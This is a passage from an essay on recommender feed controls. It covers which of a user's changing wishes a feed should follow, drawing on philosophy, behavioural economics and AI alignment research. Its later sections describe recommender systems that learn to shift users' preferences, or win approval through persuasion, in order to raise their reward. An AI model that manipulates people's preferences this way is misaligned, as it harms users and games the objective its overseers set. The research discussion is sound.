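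All participants would choose from the same stored posts, so no recommender could adapt to them during the experiment. Because those posts would age, the researchers would have to draw new ones for later sessions, keeping the same proportions of topics and values. After using the control, participants would set the original neutral panel again, once immediately and once about six weeks later, without seeing their earlier answers. Sessions would take place at the same time of day, except for one extra session at a different time to check whether answers vary with the occasion.

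Finally, each person would compare feeds ranked by their old and new settings, side by side and without labels. Repeating this with several pairs of feeds would reduce the effect of lucky guesses. Comparing against the old settings is important because a new feed that is better than the platform's ordinary ranking may be no better than the feed the person's first-day settings would have produced.

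The table gives the result that each explanation predicts if it is the only one at work.

| Explanation | Average settings after the two menus | Six weeks later | Blind comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | The same | Scattered around the same wishes | Neither feed consistently wins |
| A pull on the answer only | Different | The difference fades on the neutral panel | Neither feed consistently wins |
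| A preference that the menu formed or changed | Different | The difference lasts | The new feed wins |
| Discovery | Increasingly alike | The new settings last | The new feed wins |
| A different occasion | The same | Old settings return with the old occasion | The winner depends on the occasion |
| An adapting recommender | The same | Settings move only if the supply of posts does | Neither feed wins on the original posts |

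The experiments with unpleasant sounds suggest that an influence on people's answers can persist, at least within a session, so a difference that lasts six weeks would not by itself show that the menu had changed what people enjoy. The blind comparison is more informative about that. To separate discovery from a new preference, the researchers would also check whether the later settings predict the ratings people gave before using the control. Comparing the real feed with the stranger's would show whether seeing the results of their own settings had helped people.

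Guessing would make the blind comparisons harder to interpret, as it did with the recognition tests. If participants can tell the feeds apart in 30% of comparisons and guess in the rest, the new feed will win only 65% of the time, even if they prefer it whenever they can tell the difference. A result close to 50% could mean that people's wishes had not changed, or that the sliders had hardly changed the posts.

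The experiment would also have to be larger than most studies of feed controls. Given the noise calculated earlier, it would need about 235 people per menu to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between two menus' average changes, at the usual 5% significance threshold. In Alexandria's experiment, 44 people used the full library. Testing every slider separately would require even more people, so the researchers would do better to choose a few values to test in advance.

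Even a large study would explain groups better than individuals. If the reliability is 0.7, a single slider has to move by about 0.76 before chance is unlikely to explain the change, and the woman who swapped wisdom for cheerfulness moved neither slider that far. Asking her the same questions several more times could reveal more about her, but each repetition would give her another chance to form a preference or repeat her last answer from memory.

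## Which of a person's wishes should count

Even if researchers learned from that experiment exactly why the woman who once put wisdom ahead of cheerfulness now puts cheerfulness first, they would not know which setting her feed should follow. A menu may replace someone's wish with one that is better for her, and she may want to be rid of some wishes she has long held.

Recommender research offers little help with this. Khosrowi and Beck argue in *Like It or Not* (2026) that researchers usually defend recommenders by saying that satisfying people's preferences makes them better off, but lack a coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. Philosophers and economists have several such accounts, which lead to different answers in the woman's case.

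A user might set her feed's control panel twice, two weeks apart, and be sincere both times. The first time she mainly wants essays that will teach her something, and the second time mainly jokes and good news.

### What she would want if she knew more

The philosopher Richard Brandt thought a desire deserves weight if it would survive better information. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he imagined a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and when they matter, without praise or pressure from anyone. Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive this process or arise from it. A desire that rested on a false belief, or that someone had generalised from a few odd experiences, would probably fade.

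Using a feed for two weeks is a rough version of this treatment. When the woman first asked for wisdom, she had to imagine the posts, and now she has read them. If she has learned how few of the essays she finishes and how she feels afterwards, her later setting has the better claim to count. But a feed doesn't make all the facts equally vivid. A joke is funny at once, whereas an essay may prove useful only months later, so two weeks of reading will tend to give her more vivid evidence for cheerfulness than for wisdom.

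Peter Railton, another philosopher, changed the test slightly in two papers published in 1986. On his account, a person's good is what a fully informed version of her would want her actual, less informed self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids instead. The change matters for feeds because someone who knew everything the wise posts could teach her wouldn't need to read them, but she could sensibly advise her less informed self to.

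Such an adviser might recommend either setting, or one the woman has never tried. Her later setting should therefore be trusted only to the extent that she learned something relevant between the two choices. Thinking hard about the choice can't replace that learning, since people who give reasons for a choice sometimes like it less afterwards.

David Sobel questioned in 1994 whether anyone could do the adviser's job. To compare two lives, the adviser must know what each is like for the person living it. If she lives them one after another, her memory of the first will affect how she experiences the second. Sobel's example is the life of an Amish person who doesn't know what else society offers, which nobody can experience while remembering the alternatives. The adviser could lose her memory before each life and recover it all at the end, but then she would have memories formed from very different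 points of view and no obvious way to judge them fairly from a single one. Connie Rosati added in 1995 that so much information might change the adviser's personality, and the original person could then reasonably ask why she should care what the adviser wants for her.

These objections are weaker for feeds than for lives, because the woman can try each feed for two weeks and remember both. Still, an essay may seem slower after two weeks of jokes than it would have before. She could repeat the trial in the opposite order, but by then she would already have tried both feeds.

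Using other people as the adviser would avoid some of these problems. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) presents the problem as a comic dialogue between executives at an invented technology company. The company's ethicist proposes learning from what similar users with more life experience engaged with and what they regretted. For the woman, the best guides might be people who had used both kinds of feed for a year. If most of them settled on cheerfulness, that would be some evidence for her later setting. The evidence would be weaker if the people who got the most from essays had quit social media during the year and so were not counted.

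### Wants she is glad to have

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguished between wanting something and wanting that desire to determine what one does. His unwilling addict wants a drug but also wants to resist the craving. Frankfurt thought that people identify with some of their desires in this way and become bystanders to the others. The man who watches political quarrels in bed is a mild case. He feels their pull every night, but his wish to be free of it should count more as what he wants.

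On this account, the order in which the woman's wishes arose doesn't determine which one counts. If she is relieved that she no longer feels obliged to read essays, her later setting counts. If she sees her taste for jokes as laziness she has given in to, her earlier setting counts, even though it would predict her clicks less well.

*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) applies Frankfurt's idea to recommenders. Someone who stops on a video for twelve seconds may have enjoyed it, hated it, or looked up because their spouse was talking. They may also have watched it while wishing they didn't watch such things. Brown argues that a recommender has to ask people what they want, because viewing time doesn't distinguish these cases.

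Ashton and Franklin call wants about wants meta-preferences, and sort them into four kinds.

| | She likes the posts | She dislikes the posts |
|---|---|---|
| She approves of her reaction | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| She wishes she reacted differently | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

A person can find poetry dull and wish he didn't. A slider records how much of something a person wants, so a setting of 1 for cheerfulness could reflect a pleasure he is glad to have or one he wishes he didn't have. Ashton and Franklin argue that knowing what caused a change in taste can't show whether the change was welcome. Even if researchers proved that the feed gave a woman her taste for jokes, they would still have to ask whether she was glad to have it.

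Some of the best cases for trusting a later wish are those where a feed prompted it. Brown describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes. She began to question her sexuality because of the recommendations, but reached the answer herself. A control that let her specify everything in advance might have kept those recommendations out. Brown suggests controls that show users what a system has detected, such as a notice that they often engage with posts popular among a certain group, with an option to see more.

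However, people can endorse a wish because of a mistake. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative, so she limits contact with her relatives. But the system had chosen the posts because of where she lived. She wholeheartedly endorses her new resolve, but she might drop it if she knew why she had seen the posts. An endorsement therefore seems to count only if the person has some of the information that Brandt and Railton required.

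Gary Watson raised a different objection in 1975: a want about a want is still a want, so it is unclear why it should have more authority than the others. If it needs approval from a third want, that one will need approval from a fourth, and so on. Frankfurt had already suggested that a decisive commitment ends the series, and in 1987 he compared this to checking a sum. A person can stop when she is satisfied that another check would give the same answer, although she could always do one more.

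Frankfurt's reply seems reasonable when we consider a person's wishes at a single moment. The woman's case is harder because the desires she approves of may have changed along with her taste. Two weeks ago she wanted to want wisdom, but now she thinks that was a rather joyless ambition, and she has no doubts about this either.

*Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) discusses an example by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Mary is enrolled by default in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she prefers it. In a parallel world, she is enrolled by default in an expensive, comprehensive plan and prefers that one. The economist Robert Sugden replied to Sunstein that if a person's view of what makes him better off depends on the context, that view cannot determine which context he should choose in. Likewise, if users come to approve of whichever feed their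 starting menu leads them to, a designer can't use their approval to decide which menu to offer.

### Preferences shaped by what is on offer

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster describes adaptive preferences, which form without the person noticing and spare her the frustration of wanting what she can't have. The title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from those a person develops by deliberately teaching herself to like what is available, because she is in charge of that process.

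The woman's later setting could be a case of sour grapes, where she stopped wanting what she couldn't get. Suppose she set wisdom to 1 on a network with few good essays, got mostly motivational slogans, and gradually lost interest. The Bluesky user who asked for local posts and ended up with a feed about zines may have gone through something similar.

Elster's account suggests that a preference that merely adapts to the options should reverse when the options change, while one based on experience of both alternatives should last. To test which kind the woman has, a researcher could add several dozen excellent essays to the pool and ask her to set the panel again. If she goes back to wisdom, she had chosen the cheerful setting mostly because good essays were scarce. If she reads some of the essays and still prefers jokes, she has probably learned something about her taste, though two weeks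 of short posts might also have made her less patient with long ones.

Every preference has a cause, which is the obvious objection to Elster. The woman's earlier wish for wisdom also had a cause, perhaps parents who admired serious reading, and everyone's taste in posts depends partly on the posts they have seen. Elster accepted this but thought that some causes are of the wrong kind. To use his idea, a designer needs a way to identify those causes.

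John Christman proposed a test in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she would not have resisted its development had she been paying attention to it. A platform could apply this test to a woman whose settings have changed by telling her that its panel opened with cheerfulness and that it had few wise posts to show her. Her later setting would count if she doesn't mind, but not if she feels cheated. However, the platform would be asking her after her wishes had changed, and the process that changed them may also have made her less inclined to object.

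Donald Bruckner went further in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), arguing that people often have good reason to act on adaptive preferences if they would endorse them on reflection. Someone who stops wanting posts that don't exist saves herself some disappointment. Elster worried mainly about society, where people's satisfaction can make a poor set of options look good. The same worry applies to platforms. If the woman moved the slider only because the platform had so little of what she first asked for, it can be right to follow her later setting but wrong to credit the platform for matching it.

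### Whether a feed can transform someone

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't know the value of some choices beforehand. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what something is like and they couldn't have learned this any other way. It is personally transformative if it changes their core preferences or their sense of who they are. Tasting durian, a pungent fruit, for the first time is usually only epistemically transformative, while having a first child may be both. Prospective parents can't properly imagine what having a child will be like for them, and the preferences they would use to judge it may change once they have one. Paul suggests that they can still choose rationally by asking whether they want to find out who they would become.

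Brown notes that some decision theorists, including Richard Pettigrew, think it is rational to make such choices by looking at how similar people found the experience. Users of a feed control rarely need to predict from other people's experience whether they will like a setting, because they can see the re-ordered posts within seconds, read them for an evening and change the setting back. A new setting is usually unfamiliar in the way that durian is to someone who has never tasted it, and often less so, because most people have read jokes and essays before. Paul's argument favours the woman's later self on what each feed is like, because she has tried both.

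What people find in a feed can change them more deeply, as House's story shows. Someone might likewise find a religious community or political cause through a feed and build a new life around it. But they could not have known from any slider position what they were choosing, and most people with the same setting would have scrolled past. Choosing the setting created an opportunity for the transformation but was not itself the transformative choice. The shifts in political opinion in the experiment on X's algorithm seem smaller than such a transformation.

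A person can also try to change herself gradually. Agnes Callard calls this "aspiration" in her 2018 book of that name. One of her examples is a student who doesn't yet enjoy classical music and promises herself chocolate for staying awake to the end of a piece. The student has only a vague idea of what is good about the music. Callard says the student acts on "proleptic" reasons, which she knows to be incomplete versions of the reasons she will have if she succeeds. Callard thinks the student should be judged by the values of the music lover she is trying to become.

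This reverses the usual case for trusting the later setting. The woman may have put wisdom at 1 because she didn't enjoy such posts and hoped to learn to. If so, she was an aspirant who gave up after two weeks, and a system that always followed her latest setting would have helped her quit as soon as the reading became difficult. But she may have wanted only to seem well read. Callard would call that ambition, because the woman already understood the value of what she wanted. In that case, finding it no longer worth the trouble would be a good reason to stop.

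Aspiration also complicates a distinction in *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) between two kinds of people who say one thing and do another. Some misunderstand their own desires, so their behaviour is the better guide. Others are dissatisfied with their behaviour, and recommendations based on it will only reinforce what they want to change. When someone hopes to develop new tastes, her clicks accurately show what she enjoys now, and she may not be ashamed of it, but she hopes to enjoy something else later. The paper does list changing one's taste in music or films among the tasks for which past behaviour seems insufficient.

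A control could let users mark a setting as something they are trying to learn to like, and ask them about it again in three months. The setting would need an end date, because some users will never come to like what they chose. A user who still finds essays dull after a year of trying may never become the discerning reader whose judgement was supposed to count.

### Weighing earlier and later selves

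Pettigrew treats the problem much like a decision by a group. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes that a person facing a choice should combine the values of her past, present and future selves, giving each a weight. The feed formula makes this easy to try. If the woman's earlier setting gets a share *a* of the weight and her later setting gets the rest, the combined weights for wisdom and cheerfulness are

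a(1, 0.4) + (1 − a)(0.3, 1) = (0.3 + 0.7a, 1 − 0.6a).

Wise posts score higher than cheerful ones when 0.3 + 0.7*a* is greater than 1 − 0.6*a*, or when *a* is above about 0.54. With equal shares, cheerful posts score slightly higher.

This result depends on how she happens to use the sliders. Halving both of her later weights, to (0.15, 0.5), would have given her the same feed, but an equal average with the earlier setting would then be (0.575, 0.45), and wisdom would have the larger weight. Before combining a person's earlier and later wishes, a designer has to decide how strong a wish a full slider represented on each occasion, and the settings don't contain that information.

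It is also unclear how much weight a past self deserves. In Brandt's example, a six-year-old boy decides he wants to spend his fiftieth birthday on a roller coaster. Hardly anyone thinks this gives him a reason to go when he turns 50. Pettigrew argues that past selves do have a claim when a person benefits from sacrifices they made. Someone who spent years learning a language might owe her former self a few posts in it, but a past self who spent half a minute choosing a setting has a much weaker claim.

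Counting the woman's future wishes is difficult for a different reason. A system would have to predict what she will want next month, and it can help make its own prediction come true. That is why computer scientists have built formal models of preferences that a recommender can influence. Lyngs and colleagues ask a simpler version of Pettigrew's question, which is whether a user's most recent preference or an average over the past day, week or year shows what the user really wants, but they don't find a decisive answer.

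### The search for a true preference

Choosing between the woman's two settings would be easier if one of them came closer to a stable underlying preference. Many behavioural economists have looked for such a preference behind inconsistent choices. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which students who already owned a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 for it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning a mug seems a poor reason to more than double its value, but that doesn't show which valuation is wrong.

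Economists who use preference purification treat such inconsistencies as mistakes. They try to work out what people would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control, then use those preferences to judge what is good for those people. Applied to a feed, this would mean removing the effects of menu order, tiredness and so on until only one setting remained.

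Infante and colleagues object that this assumes an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists have no theory of how such an agent would arrive at its preferences. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations, and knows everything about how cake affects health and pleasure. If those facts don't settle whether cake or fruit is better overall, SuperReasoner breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is in front.

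The woman could be in the same position. Even with a perfect memory, full knowledge of every post and complete self-control, she would still have to decide how much laughter is worth how much learning. She might answer (1, 0.4) with one panel and (0.3, 1) with another without making a mistake. This is a problem for Brandt and Railton too, since a fully informed adviser might be just as undecided.

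A person's second answer may not have been the right one all along, even if they say it corrects the first. The statistician Leonard Savage once preferred a guaranteed $500,000 to a gamble that offered a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together, these choices violated his own theory of rational choice. Savage rearranged the gambles as numbered lottery tickets, reconsidered his preferences and reversed the second choice, feeling that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues point out that he had used his preference in a third situation to override one of the other two. A different rearrangement might have led him to revise the first choice instead.

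They accept that some choices are plain mistakes, as when consumers pay more than they need to for identical electricity. A feed user makes the same kind of mistake when she sets a filter that matches none of the posts she wanted to block, and we can recognize it without a theory of her inner self.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that someone's preference can be obvious even if we don't assume an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, he prefers fruit to cake. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer that Joe may also value small pleasures and a little spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would regret having brought too little money to buy it. Asking Joe which situation shows his true self doesn't help, because his answer could also depend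 on where he is when asked.

The woman might similarly regret her jokes when she plans her week on Sunday afternoon, and regret her essays when she opens the app after work on Wednesday night. This is a problem for another proposal in Lyngs and colleagues' dialogue, which is to have users look back on what they did and train the system to minimise their regret. One character objects that a person might have regretted the alternative even more. A system that collected regrets only on Sundays would favour the essays.

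A defender of purification could drop the inner agent and look for the most consistent version of the woman that requires the fewest changes to what she actually thinks and wants. This would help if she had set wisdom high to prepare for an exam and then forgotten about the exam. But if she just weighed two good things differently on two occasions, she could become consistent by giving up either answer, and neither change is obviously smaller.

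### Doing without a true preference

Douglas Bernheim, an economist who helped develop one of the methods that Infante and colleagues criticise, argued in 2016 that welfare economics doesn't need true preferences. He accepts that people probably construct their preferences as they need them, but he would still defer to their choices except where they misunderstand what their options lead to.

In his example, Norma chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She picks the yellow one because she wrongly remembers that it contains bananas, which she likes better than apples. Her choice of box doesn't deserve deference, because she would have taken the apples if she had looked inside, though nothing is wrong with her taste in fruit. A slider is like a closed box. If the woman set wisdom to 1 expecting essays and got slogans, a designer can disregard that setting without claiming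 to know what she truly wanted.

If the woman was properly informed when she chose each setting, Bernheim would keep both. He counts one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the price someone puts on an object varies between $3 and $5, for example, he concludes only that it is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to them. The table applies this rule to the woman's feed, with two posts, D and E, added to the three used earlier.

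| Post | Wisdom | Cheerfulness | Score, earlier setting | Score, later setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both settings rank D above A and C, and both rank E last, so a feed that respected both would do the same. The settings disagree about the order of A, B and C, and about whether B or D should come first, so the method doesn't settle those questions. An economist could stop at this partial ranking, but a feed still has to put either B or D at the top.

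Infante and colleagues would let a designer fill the gap with a convention, such as following the latest setting or averaging the two, provided nobody presents the result as the person's hidden wish. They call this regularisation and compare it to the rough decisions economists make when a model needs one home address for each worker and some workers have two. A platform that follows the woman's latest setting could honestly call this its rule, but it couldn't claim to have found out what she really wants.

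Economists still disagree about how much of the older approach survives. Thoma (2021) argues that the framework Bernheim developed with Antonio Rangel can withstand Sugden's criticism if economists rethink why they measure welfare by people's choices. Bernheim (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, responds to Sugden and finds limitations in his alternative. Sugden (2021) maintains that most of the field still relies on the idea of an inner rational agent. His alternative puts opportunity before welfare and focuses on whether people can get what they might want to choose, even if their choices are inconsistent.

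On Sugden's approach, the platform should follow the woman's later setting because she chose it and is free to change it, whether or not it is wiser or truer than the earlier one. The platform should also make it easy for her to go back, perhaps by letting her name and save both settings. This suits someone who wants essays on Sundays and jokes on Wednesdays. It is less helpful for people who never open the settings, because somebody else has to choose their default.

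Lyngs and colleagues suggest also letting users choose how a system infers their preferences. They think some measures of what people want, including clicks and time spent on a service, are clearly bad, but that no argument decisively shows which of the others is best. The woman could set her feed to follow what she engages with, what she approves of when she looks back, or what similar people settled on after trying both. She might well pick one rule on Sunday and another on Wednesday, as Joe would, but at least she would know which of her wishes the feed was following.

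## Building a feed objective from wishes that move

A user may decide which of her wishes her feed should follow, but the ranking system still needs a quantity to maximise. A large platform has to build that quantity from evidence it can collect about millions of people. Nearly all of them click and watch, but few answer questions or move sliders. A platform that aimed only to please its users would therefore have a much easier job if it could infer what they want from what they do.

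### When a longer session is a worse one

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, though the guest may have been hoping the host would take it away. They assume in their model that the platform has good intentions, so any failure must come from misreading users rather than chasing profit.

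In the model, two systems inside the user decide whether she keeps scrolling. System 1 is impulsive, and if a post appeals to it she moves on to the next one automatically. System 2 thinks ahead, but gets to decide only when system 1 has lost interest. Each post is worth v to system 2 on average, until she has had enough. After each post there is a probability q that she still wants more. Every post also costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. The probability that a post hooks system 1 is p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". On average,

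posts per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In each formula, the first part covers the posts she wants to see and the second part covers those she scrolls through because she can't stop. If the expected benefit is negative, she doesn't open the app. The table shows four feeds for a user with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Posts per session | Benefit |
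|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As hard to stop as she will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

Two of these feeds produce sessions of nine posts, but one is worth nine times as much to her as the other. A platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps making the feed more moreish, her sessions grow to ten posts, and then she abruptly quits.

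Some moreishness can be good for her if the posts that hook system 1 are also more enjoyable. Suppose v = 2 + 0.8p. Her benefit is then greatest at p = 0.5, where she reads six posts and gains 6, compared with 5 in the original feed. But her sessions are longest at about p = 0.9, where she reads between 13 and 14 posts and gains nothing.

The model assumes that system 2's preferences are the user's "actual" preferences. Someone who plans on Sunday to read essays but wants jokes on Wednesday might not agree that the planner is her real self. Without that assumption, the formulas still show that behaviour mixes two kinds of wanting, but not which kind the platform should serve.

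There is some evidence of the same mismatch on a real platform. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) found that Twitter's engagement ranking showed people more emotionally charged posts attacking the other side than a chronological feed did. Users said these posts made them feel worse.

Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a well-meaning outsider would have the same difficulty. A browser extension that re-ranked posts using only a person's activity would also favour whatever kept her scrolling. To do better, it would need other evidence, such as her answers to questions.

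### Preferences that are easier to satisfy

Asking people what they want doesn't solve the problem if the system can change their answers. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) note in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more posts suit them. A recommender that plans ahead to maximise long-term engagement can therefore increase it by moving people towards those preferences. The system can find this strategy by trial and error, without anyone at the company intending it.

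They propose that designers predict such shifts before they release a new recommender. The designers first train a model on records of what people were offered and what they chose, to infer how their preferences developed. The designers then run the model forward to predict how the same people's preferences would change under the new recommender.

To decide whether a shift is worrying, they compare it with a "safe" one, such as the way a person's preferences would drift if she saw randomly chosen posts. The measure adds up, over all the posts she picks,

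value by her shifted preferences − value by her safe preferences.

For example, suppose the recommender has made someone keen on gaming videos, and she now values each one at 0.9. If she would have valued it at 0.3 after some time with the random feed, each video adds 0.6 to the total. A total near zero means she would have liked the same posts anyway.

In simulations, a recommender that planned ahead drove users' preferences towards a single point, and one that considered only the next choice did so to a lesser degree. On the safety measure, the recommender that planned ahead scored 35% worse than the one that didn't, which scored 40% worse than a system trained to avoid unsafe shifts in preferences.

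These users were simulated, and their tastes changed according to an equation from earlier research, so the results don't show how far any real platform shifts its users. The random feed is also a questionable baseline, because it exposes people to whatever is most common on the network. The measure penalises welcome changes as well as unwelcome ones, so a system would lose points for introducing a classic rock fan to electronic music. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback because they prefer to be cautious.

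### Three ways to judge the same feed

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which of a person's preferences should be used to score a system that can change them. In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He doesn't want to see them at first, so each one counts as −100, but if he becomes a believer he does want to see them, and each one counts as 100. No way of running the system is best by both his original and his later preferences.

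A milder version shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a man likes council news and dislikes political quarrels, but a week of quarrels would give him a lasting taste for them. The table shows what a week of each feed is worth to him.

| Feed for a week | By his original taste | By his acquired taste |
|---|---|---|
| Council news | 5 | 2 |
| Political quarrels | −10 | 8 |

The platform is choosing between showing the user ten weeks of news and ten weeks of quarrels. For each option, it adds up R_θ(week 1) + R_θ(week 2) + …, where R is the value of a week's feed and θ is the taste used to judge it. For θ, it can use the user's taste at the start, in each week, or at the end.

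| Taste used to judge each week | Ten weeks of news | Ten weeks of quarrels | Feed chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 50 | −100 | News |
| Current | 50 | 62 | Quarrels |
| Final | 50 | 80 | Quarrels |

If each week is scored by the taste he has at the time, the platform is rewarded for changing his taste, provided it has enough time. The first week of quarrels scores −10 points and each later week scores 8, while every week of news scores 5. The two feeds are level at 30 points after six weeks, and the quarrel feed is ahead from then on. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with one irreversible change of taste. If the person's average score after the change is higher than any he could reach without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about.

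Judging by his final taste is even more open to manipulation. Quarrels win 8 to 5 after only one week, because his original objection no longer counts.

Planning only a short way ahead removes some of these incentives but creates others. A system that considers one step at a time will always choose clickbait, because people click on it now and lose trust in the feed later. Carroll and colleagues therefore conclude that no planning period is safe for every kind of influence.

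Judging by his initial taste protects him here, but it can also lock him into that taste. Suppose he already liked quarrels when the platform first asked. Judged by that taste, quarrels would beat news by 8 to 2 every week. If he tired of them in the fourth week, the system would keep showing them, and another week of quarrels might well revive his interest. Asking him again then wouldn't help, because he would sincerely repeat his first answer.

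Fulfilling an initial wish can also make a person unhappy. In another of the paper's examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that judged everything by his original ambition would push him into poetry and then keep him there.

The arithmetic can't determine which taste to use in judging the feed. If the quarrels were replaced with difficult essays that someone dislikes for a week and then loves, all the numbers could stay the same, but many people would now want the system to keep showing the essays through the bad first week. A designer therefore has to decide which wishes the feed should follow.

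Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find faults in all of them. Some can reward unwanted influence, while others are so cautious that the system may do nothing. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as having no system, no matter which tastes they might come to have.

Suppose that without a recommender the man would see a chronological feed worth 1 point a week by either taste. Council news passes the test because it is worth 5 points by his original taste and 2 by his acquired one. Quarrels fail because they are worth −10 by one of the tastes. But if the chronological feed were worth 3 points by his acquired taste, the news would fail too, and the platform would have to turn the recommender off. Bernheim's approach leaves a similar gap when a person's choices conflict.

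These examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would on a real platform. The experiment on X, for instance, didn't test whether shifting people's political opinions helped the algorithm meet its objective.

### Keeping a setting up to date

A working feed control needs a simple rule for what to do with a setting as it ages. The table compares four.

| Rule | What has to stay stable | How it fails |
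|---|---|---|
| Keep the setting until the user changes it | The wish, for as long as the setting stands | An outdated setting looks like a settled one |
| Let old settings fade | The wish, for roughly as long as a setting keeps half its weight | Silence counts as a change of mind |
| Ask again | The wish, until the next question | People repeat themselves or stop answering |
| Go by later approval | The standard by which the person judges her feed | The system gains by changing that standard |

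Keeping a setting fixed is one way to judge a feed by the user's initial taste. This works well when people want to protect a wish from their own later moods, as when someone recovering from an eating disorder blocks diet videos. It is a poor fit for passing interests because users forget their settings. Someone who asked for World Cup clips could still be getting them the following spring.

Fading gives each statement less weight as it gets older. With a half-life of 30 days, a setting keeps half its weight after a month and a quarter after two. If a user set wisdom to 1 sixty days ago and to 0.3 today, the system would use

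(0.25 × 1 + 1 × 0.3) / 1.25 = 0.44.

How quickly a feed should discount old settings depends on how fast wishes drift compared with how noisy the answers are. If her wish hasn't moved, both answers are equally good evidence, and the best estimate is their average, 0.65. If wishes typically drift between two answers by about as much as the error in a single answer, the newer one should get two-thirds of the weight, which gives 0.53. A designer needs at least three rounds of answers to separate drift from noise.

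Letting settings fade is risky when a user gives no new instructions for months. If her settings count for less over time while she keeps clicking, the feed will gradually return to engagement ranking without her asking. The person who blocked diet videos would start to see them again because she was satisfied with the block and left it alone.

Asking users again avoids having to guess what it means when they say nothing. Each wish then has to last only until the next question, but people have to answer, and Compass users ignored most of its prompts. Showing the old setting may bias the new answer towards it, so starting the slider at zero would give better evidence, though it would be more work for the user. Even honest, independent answers can't show whether the feed has shaped the wish since the user was last asked.

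Judging a feed by users' later approval allows for people who come to like what they chose, or who regret it. A platform might ask a user after six weeks whether she is glad her feed changed. But this resembles judging by final taste, so training a system to win approval would also train it to persuade. A company could reduce this risk by keeping the answers out of training and using them only to decide which version of the system to keep. Some risk would remain, because testing hundreds of versions and keeping the best-liked ones still selects for whatever produces approval, including persuasion.

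One safeguard would be to ask for the user's approval both before and after her tastes change. Beforehand, she says how she would feel about coming to enjoy quarrels, or essays. Afterwards, she says whether she is glad of the change. The system counts the change as a success only if both answers are favourable. This would protect the man who likes council news and still allow someone who wants to enjoy essays to change. But it would miss welcome changes that nobody thought to ask about beforehand.

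A platform could apply different rules to different kinds of requests. It could keep blocks until the user lifts them, let topic preferences gradually lose weight, and ask again about general qualities such as tone, which people find harder to judge.

### Shape Your Feed

*Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has tested on a very large scale. It combines users' stated wishes with their engagement. Users can speak or write to Meta's AI assistant, choose or type topics on a settings page, or press a button on a post. A language model writes the button labels to suit each post, so that someone who dislikes a post can say whether they dislike its subject or its style.

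The system turns this input into an editable text profile of what the user likes and dislikes, and how strongly. When she adds something, a language model merges entries that mean the same thing, strengthens those that keep coming up, removes contradictory ones, and adds related interests.

Removing contradictions keeps the profile usable, but it requires the software to classify two wishes as conflicting. If a user asks for political news one morning and less politics that night, the model might delete the earlier request even though she meant both. The system does keep a separate history of her requests, which could help it recognise such a pattern. Adding related interests may also put things in the profile that the user never wanted, such as amplifiers when she asked for guitars.

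When a profile gains a new interest, the system searches the platform for suitable posts and adds some of them to the usual batch. This partly overcomes a limit of ordinary re-ranking, which can only re-order posts that an engagement filter has already chosen. A small language model then scores how well each post matches the profile, with negative scores for posts that match a dislike. The system removes any post that scores below a threshold and ranks the others by

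score = α × alignment + (1 − α) × engagement,

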